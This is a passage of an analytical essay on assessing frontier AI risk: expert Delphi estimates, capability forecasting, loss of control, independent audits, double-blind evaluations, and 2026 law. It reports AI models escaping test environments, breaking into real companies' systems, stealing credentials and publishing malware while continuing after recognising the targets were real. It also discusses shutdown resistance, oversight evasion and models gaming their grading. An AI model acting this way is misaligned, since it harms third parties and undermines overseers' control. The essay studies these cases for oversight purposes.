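To connect such a tree to the tests of the previous section, an analyst has to specify how its probabilities change with a model's test score. For instance, the analyst might estimate that a model which breaks into 60 of 100 practice networks raises the chance of a successful break-in from 10% to 20%. This step is the weakest part of a quantitative risk model. In the biology trial, models that had outscored experts on benchmarks made no clear difference to how many novices finished. Without a trial to measure the effect, analysts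 have to ask people to estimate it.

### Asking experts

In the Delphi method, experts give estimates and reasons anonymously, see what the others wrote, and may then revise their estimates. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used it in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, running three rounds in late 2025 with 272 experts, who judged 24 risks over the next five years. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it involved, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy.

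In Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if organisations and governments carry on as they are. Dangerous capabilities ranked highest, at 21.5%. Assuming practical, cost-effective countermeasures, the experts still put five risks at 10% or more: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm at 12% each, and unemployment and inequality, and the concentration of power, at 11% each.

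These percentages can't all be taken at face value. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9^18, or 85%. The implied total is lower because the risks overlap, but we can't tell from the averages by how much. For example, an AI-assisted biological attack could fall under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. Under the definition, a $100 billion loss also counts the same as a million deaths, so experts may have had very different events in mind.

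Saeri and colleagues say that the Delphi percentages summarise belief and are not calibrated frequencies. The biology trial gives reason to take this warning seriously. Before it began, subject experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish. Both predictions were too high, and the large gap they expected did not appear. The Delphi ranking is probably more useful than the percentages, though small differences in rank mean little.

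### Safety cases and the limits of insurance methods

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It builds on an event tree by adding a claim that somebody has to defend. In the invented example, a developer might claim that its model adds no more than $2 million a year to the expected loss. That holds if safeguards stop 90% of the attackers from using the model, because the average success rate is then 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 3%, or 1.2%, and the expected loss is $12 million. Critics can then question whether the safeguards stop 90% of attackers, and whether the blocked attackers give up on AI or switch to a model that anyone can download.

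The 2025 edition said a safety case should "convincingly demonstrate" that a system is safe. The 2026 edition says it should model the risks, state the assumptions and "convincingly argue" that the system is safe. The softer wording better reflects how uncertain the estimates are.

Insurers have long experience of quantifying risk, and Song and colleagues consider their methods very useful for harms that translate easily into money. They also warn that these methods can miss risks that interact or affect a whole system. Suppose 1,000 companies each face a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. If the losses are independent, an insurer can expect about 10 claims a year and will rarely see more than 20. If all the companies instead rely on the same AI model, and the 1% is the chance of a flaw that affects them all, the expected loss is still $10 million a year. But it would come, on average,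 as a single $1 billion loss every 100 years, and an insurer could not detect the risk from claims in the years without one. Harms such as a loss of public trust or democratic control may never appear in claims.

### Forecasting capabilities

All these estimates describe a particular moment, and the models keep improving. The best-known measure of how fast they improve is the time horizon, used by METR, a research group that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that public models reach up to 27 hours on its newest tasks and that horizons double about every 3.6 months.

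A projection multiplies the current horizon by 2^(t/d), where t is the time ahead and d is the doubling time. In a year, a 27-hour horizon would grow to about 270 hours (nearly seven working weeks) if d is 3.6 months, but to about 89 hours (just over two working weeks) if d is seven months. Both rates are fast, but they lead to quite different schedules for repeating dangerous-capability tests.

The doubling time depends partly on the test. METR put the horizon at about one hour in March 2025, and a rise from 1 to 27 hours in 20 months means a doubling every 4.2 months, not every 3.6. But the 27-hour figure comes from new and harder tasks, so the two horizons are not directly comparable. Costa's audit, which covers evidence up to 12 August 2026, estimated the effect of an earlier change of tasks. Across seven systems that METR had scored on both versions, a doubling on the old version corresponded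 to about a 2.3-fold rise on the new one. A trend that doubled every seven months on the old version would therefore double every 5.8 months on the new one, with no change in the models. Because the sample is only seven systems, the true effect could be close to zero or about twice as large.

Costa also found that forecasters rely heavily on METR, which supplied 52 of the 71 measurements (73%). Only 7 of the 62 systems had both a time horizon and an estimate of the computing power used in training, and none of the 35 open-weight models had a time horizon. Forecasts of when open-weight models will reach a dangerous level therefore depend on assumptions about how far they trail closed models. These limitations don't cast doubt on the growth itself, but a forecast with a date should include the version of the test and a range of doubling times.

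### Loss of control

The chapter's hardest forecasting problem is loss of control. No such event has happened, so there is no base rate for estimating its probability. The Singapore Consensus proposes tracking precursors instead. These include capabilities such as planning and acting alone, evading oversight, acquiring money and computing power, and doing AI research. Researchers also study propensity, meaning how often and why a system uses such abilities against its developer's wishes. The 2026 text adds experiments on whether agents can copy themselves, resist shutdown or improve their own supporting software.

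Researchers can measure the precursors today, but a model that resists shutdown in a laboratory would still have to get past real defences. Song and colleagues therefore suggest also estimating how likely each control strategy is to succeed. They cite a group at MIT that set out to quantify how reliably weaker systems can oversee stronger ones. Event trees are poorly suited to other routes. For example, people might release highly autonomous agents on purpose, or hand over economic and political influence so gradually that no single step looks like a failure.

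For these reasons the 2026 authors call the assessment of this risk "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science", which is a fair description. Like the 2025 authors, they judge that current capabilities are insufficient for a loss of control. They made this judgement in July 2026, and at METR's rate time horizons would have more than doubled since.

Experts disagree widely about how likely humans are to lose control of AI. The 2025 edition quotes the International AI Safety Report as saying that some consider loss of control within several years implausible and others consider it likely. The revised subsection omits that passage, although the disagreement continues. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, spoke in November 2026 of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'*. He worries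 that training rewards models for scoring well rather than for actually helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan take another view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, from the same month. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, but they don't assume that this will lead to superintelligence. They think people and organisations will change slowly, and that this will limit how quickly AI affects the world.

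The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Christiano's argument concerns the goals models learn in training, and slow adoption by companies would not remove that danger if a few developers ran such models internally. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan rely partly on a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended tasks. METR reported in November that models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score, though it finds their progress there harder to measure.

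## Independent audits, secure access and the developer's own organisation

When a developer decides whether to release a model, it relies mostly on tests that it ran itself or invited others to run, and it benefits from good results. The chapter therefore calls for outsiders to check the results. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) cite the Boeing 737 MAX as a warning, because regulators had let Boeing certify too much of its own work. They argue that publishing more information would not be enough, since many details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. An auditor can examine them in private and publish a conclusion.

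### An audit from scope to decision

Suppose a developer claims that its new model cannot help anyone carry out a novel cyberattack. The auditor and the developer first agree on which risks and systems the audit will cover. A developer usually has many versions of a model in use, so an audit can correctly clear the public product and miss a riskier internal version with wider permissions.

They then agree on what the auditor may see and for how long. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own tests and write down the success criteria before they see the results. Auditors should also confirm that the tested model matches the one in use, because loosening a filter or adding a tool can invalidate a finding. The developer may correct factual errors in the draft. The final report gives the scope, the level of confidence, the conclusions and the reasoning. Executives and the board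 get the full text, and the public may get a shorter version.

The last step is using audit results in decisions, which both editions list as an open research problem. Brundage and colleagues propose that a favourable conclusion should lapse when the model or its safeguards change materially. This would stop a company from relying on an outdated pass, but it wouldn't oblige the company to act on a bad result. That obligation has to come from the company's own thresholds or from the law.

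### What each level of access establishes

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues distinguish three depths of access to a model in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026). With black-box access, auditors send queries and read the outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning. They may also get a version of the model without the usual refusals. Black-box testing can prove that a dangerous capability exists but, like any limited set of trials, gives only weak evidence that one is absent.

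Grey-box access adds some of the model's internals, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next token. Suppose a model gives one particular harmful answer once in 100,000 attempts. An auditor who can only sample needs about 300,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it, while one who can see the token probabilities can multiply them to calculate the answer's probability in a single pass. This works only for one exact wording, so auditors still need to sample. With grey-box access, they can also retrain the model on their own data, which helps to show whether an ability is missing or suppressed.

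White-box access lets auditors see and alter everything inside the model. They can look for hidden behaviour that no query triggered, for example by searching for internal patterns associated with lying.

Even white-box access reveals nothing about how the company behaves. For that, auditors need release checklists, incident reports, records of computing use and interviews with staff. Brundage and colleagues combine both kinds of access into four levels of assurance, with cost estimates that they call very uncertain:

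| Level | Time and cost | What auditors see | What they can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Outputs of several model versions, some internal documents | Practice that differs from the documents; any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some model internals, decision records, staff in several departments | Problems in systems they did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
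| 3, high | Several years; possibly several million dollars a year | All model internals, all relevant staff and decisions | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion |
| 4, very high | Continuous; possibly several million dollars a year | The same, plus hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier developers in general and level 2 soon for the most advanced, and they consider levels 3 and 4 infeasible for now. The terms for types of access aren't settled. Charnock and colleagues count raw next-token scores as grey-box access, while Brundage and colleagues include them in the black-box access of level 1.

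Practice at the end of 2025 was mostly below level 1. Brundage and colleagues found that most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is enough time to find obvious problems but rarely enough to build new tests or repeat failed ones.

### Testing without seeing the model or the tests

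Developers fear that their models' parameters will leak, and evaluators fear the same for their tests, because a developer that has seen the questions may train on them, even by accident. Both editions therefore describe a double-blind ideal, in which the evaluator cannot read the parameters and the developer cannot see the exact tests. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) points out that most proposals protect only the developer. If auditors study a model through an interface on the company's servers, for instance, the parameters stay safe but the company can see the tests.

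Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, solve this with a secure enclave, a processor that encrypts everything in its memory with keys that no software can read out. The procedure runs roughly as follows:

1. One party starts the enclave, usually on rented cloud computers.
2. The chip signs a digital fingerprint of the software it is running, and both parties compare the fingerprint with the one they expect.
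3. The developer uploads the model and the evaluator uploads the tests, both encrypted.
4. Each party reviews the other's code. A party may black out secret passages if a program confirms that they use only approved functions, none of which can send data out.
5. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the tests and releases the agreed results.

OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes an early trial in 2024 that involved Anthropic and the UK institute but used only GPT-2, an old public model, and part of a public biology dataset. In August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a trial on a commercial model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The auditing institute AVERI tested it with unreleased prompts on weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and Singapore's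 AI safety institute used its own prompts about content harmful in Singapore. The trial kept the prompts and responses hidden from Google and the model's parameters hidden from the evaluators.

Trask and colleagues explain that the protection was weaker than ideal. An enclave is secure as long as the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer do not collude against the user. Here the cloud provider was Google, which also owned the model and ran the service that verified the fingerprint. AVERI also could not inspect all of Google's code, because rewriting it with public components would have taken too much work. AVERI knowingly accepted this. The arrangement still makes an accidental leak of the tests much less likely than an ordinary query interface does, but a suspicious evaluator would have to trust Google more than the design intends.

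Model size is another obstacle. The pilot used one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs at least 13 such chips for the parameters alone, and Trask and colleagues have not yet extended the method to clusters. Encryption adds less than 5% to the computing, and legal agreements and code review were the larger burden.

The 2026 edition describes an "implementation gap" between the secure auditing infrastructure that developers could use and what they do use. This description is right about longer access, document rooms, staff interviews and non-disclosure agreements, which other industries use routinely. It is premature for double-blind tests of the largest models, because the engineering is unfinished. NIST is working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both sides' data.

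### When a test reaches outsiders

The chapter calls for infrastructure that protects the developer's secrets and the evaluator's tests. Events in 2026 showed that it also has to protect third parties. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment through an unknown software flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and published its findings in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

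In all three incidents, Claude was doing a capture-the-flag exercise in an environment built by Irregular, a security testing company. The prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet by mistake.

In one exercise, the fictional target shared its name with a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real company's systems, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. It continued after recognising that the target was real. In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, and fifteen real systems ran it within about an hour. One of them was a security company's scanner, and the model used credentials stolen from it to get further into that company's infrastructure. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke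 into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

By the time Anthropic published, it had reached two of the three victims, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic's first search had also missed an incident. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026, added this fourth incident, which occurred in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic staff found the relevant transcripts before METR's outside review began, while preparing material for it. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious.

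In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September, it judged the models' behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Anthropic was assessing its own models both times, which is a good reason to have METR investigate. Anthropic agreed to give METR wide access to transcripts and to let employees share confidential information, initially for eight weeks.

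Simple precautions might have prevented the harm. Anthropic says that it and Irregular could have checked every route to the internet beforehand and watched the logs live, and that a prompt stating which systems were off limits would probably have helped. Closing accidental connections isn't enough, though, because Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in a separate test where the UK institute had deliberately given it internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

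The incidents also show a difficulty with the double-blind ideal. Anthropic found all four by searching transcripts, which a developer cannot see in a double-blind test, so the evaluator would have to watch for harm to outsiders. An enclave that blocks outgoing traffic would contain the model, but it would also rule out tests that need the live internet.

### Whether a warning reaches someone who can act

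The chapter's section on system safety assessment covers the organisation around a model. It follows a long-established practice in aviation and nuclear power, where engineers check whether a critical system keeps working when a person makes a mistake, an insider turns hostile or a component fails. An AI company's process for reporting worrying results to senior leadership can fail for the same reasons.

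In the invented example, the developer's model broke into 60 of 100 practice networks when the threshold was 50, and a tester reported the result. Unlike tests of the model, dated decision records and interviews with staff can show whether the tester's manager passed the result on, whether anybody with the power to delay the release saw it before the launch, and whether the threshold was still 50 a week later.

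The last question relates to the 2026 edition's remark that some companies revised their safety frameworks when they crossed a threshold or when new rules took effect. The remark is hard to assess because the text doesn't name the companies or say whether the revisions made the frameworks looser or stricter. A company may have a good reason to revise its framework, such as a better test showing that the old threshold was badly placed. But if the invented developer moves its threshold from 50 to 70 after seeing a score of 60, the threshold no longer constrains it. An auditor would need the version of the framework in force on the day of the test, the reasons for the change and the name of whoever approved it.

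The claim that organisational safety audits are uncommon has better support. Brundage and colleagues found that, at the end of 2025, outside assessments focused on models and covered governance or safety culture comparatively rarely. They count METR's review of a risk report by Anthropic among the first audits to reach even level 1. Their finding is only partly independent confirmation, because Bengio and two of the 2026 edition's three lead writers are co-authors. METR's new investigation goes further into a company's affairs, but it began only after the harm had occurred.

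### What rivals would share

The Consensus uses the term "area of mutual interest" for research and information that competitors gain from sharing, as Boeing and Airbus do with safety information. Examples include thresholds and warnings. A company or country that finds that criminals could misuse a new system on a global scale may want to warn others so that they can reduce the risk.

The events of July support this. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records, and Anthropic then urged other developers to do the same. Song and colleagues make an exception for methods of drawing out more dangerous capabilities, which could help an attacker as much as a tester. Findings and methods overlap, since a warning is more convincing when it explains how the tester got the result. One compromise would be to share the finding widely and the method only with a few vetted auditors.

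### Cost, secrecy and independence

A level 2 audit at $1 million would be 0.1% of the cost of a billion-dollar system, so the fee is a weak objection. A stronger one is the staff time developers need to supervise auditors and set up safeguards. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard contracts and a single contact person. Longer access can also delay a release, and the model may change enough during that time to make the auditors' version out of date.

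The token probabilities that help auditors can also reveal details of a model's design, and auditors who work for several developers may carry know-how from one to another. To protect developers' secrets, Charnock and colleagues propose legal agreements, accounts that expire, and interfaces that keep parameters on the developer's servers. They expect this to be enough, mainly because such measures work in other industries.

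Independence is the hardest of the three. Auditors who depend on a client for income or future access have a reason to be lenient, and Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can result. In other fields, a common warning level is when one client provides 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees. A firm whose clients paid equal fees would need at least seven to stay below 15%, which is difficult when so few companies build frontier models. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, public registers of conflicts of interest, a body that inspects auditors, and research into other ways of paying them. Several co-authors work for organisations that carry out assessments and would gain from more demand for them.

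### Law and practice in late 2026

Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. The code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations but doesn't specify what access is appropriate. "Appropriate" can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, and Charnock and colleagues match these to black-, grey- and white-box access respectively. On that reading, a company could comply by giving only black-box access.

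In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. This period is about as long as the EU's 20 business days, but in the US the government does the testing. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but in the same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls the result licensing in practice. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information on the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, so outsiders cannot judge how thorough the testing is.

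Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that Congress was considering three major proposals on 4 December, none of which had become law. Each would create a regulator, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release. The draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies, where they might see how companies make decisions as well as what models do.

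Britain relies on cooperation, and the UK institute describes its security work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. Singapore has put forward proposals without legal force through the Consensus it convened. The 2026 edition calls for independent testers to turn research into repeatable methods, objective reports and certification schemes, and for shared reporting of serious AI-enabled cyber incidents. The July cases suggest that developers and testers should have the duty to report, because the victims Anthropic reached had noticed nothing and a scheme that waits for victims to come forward would have missed them.
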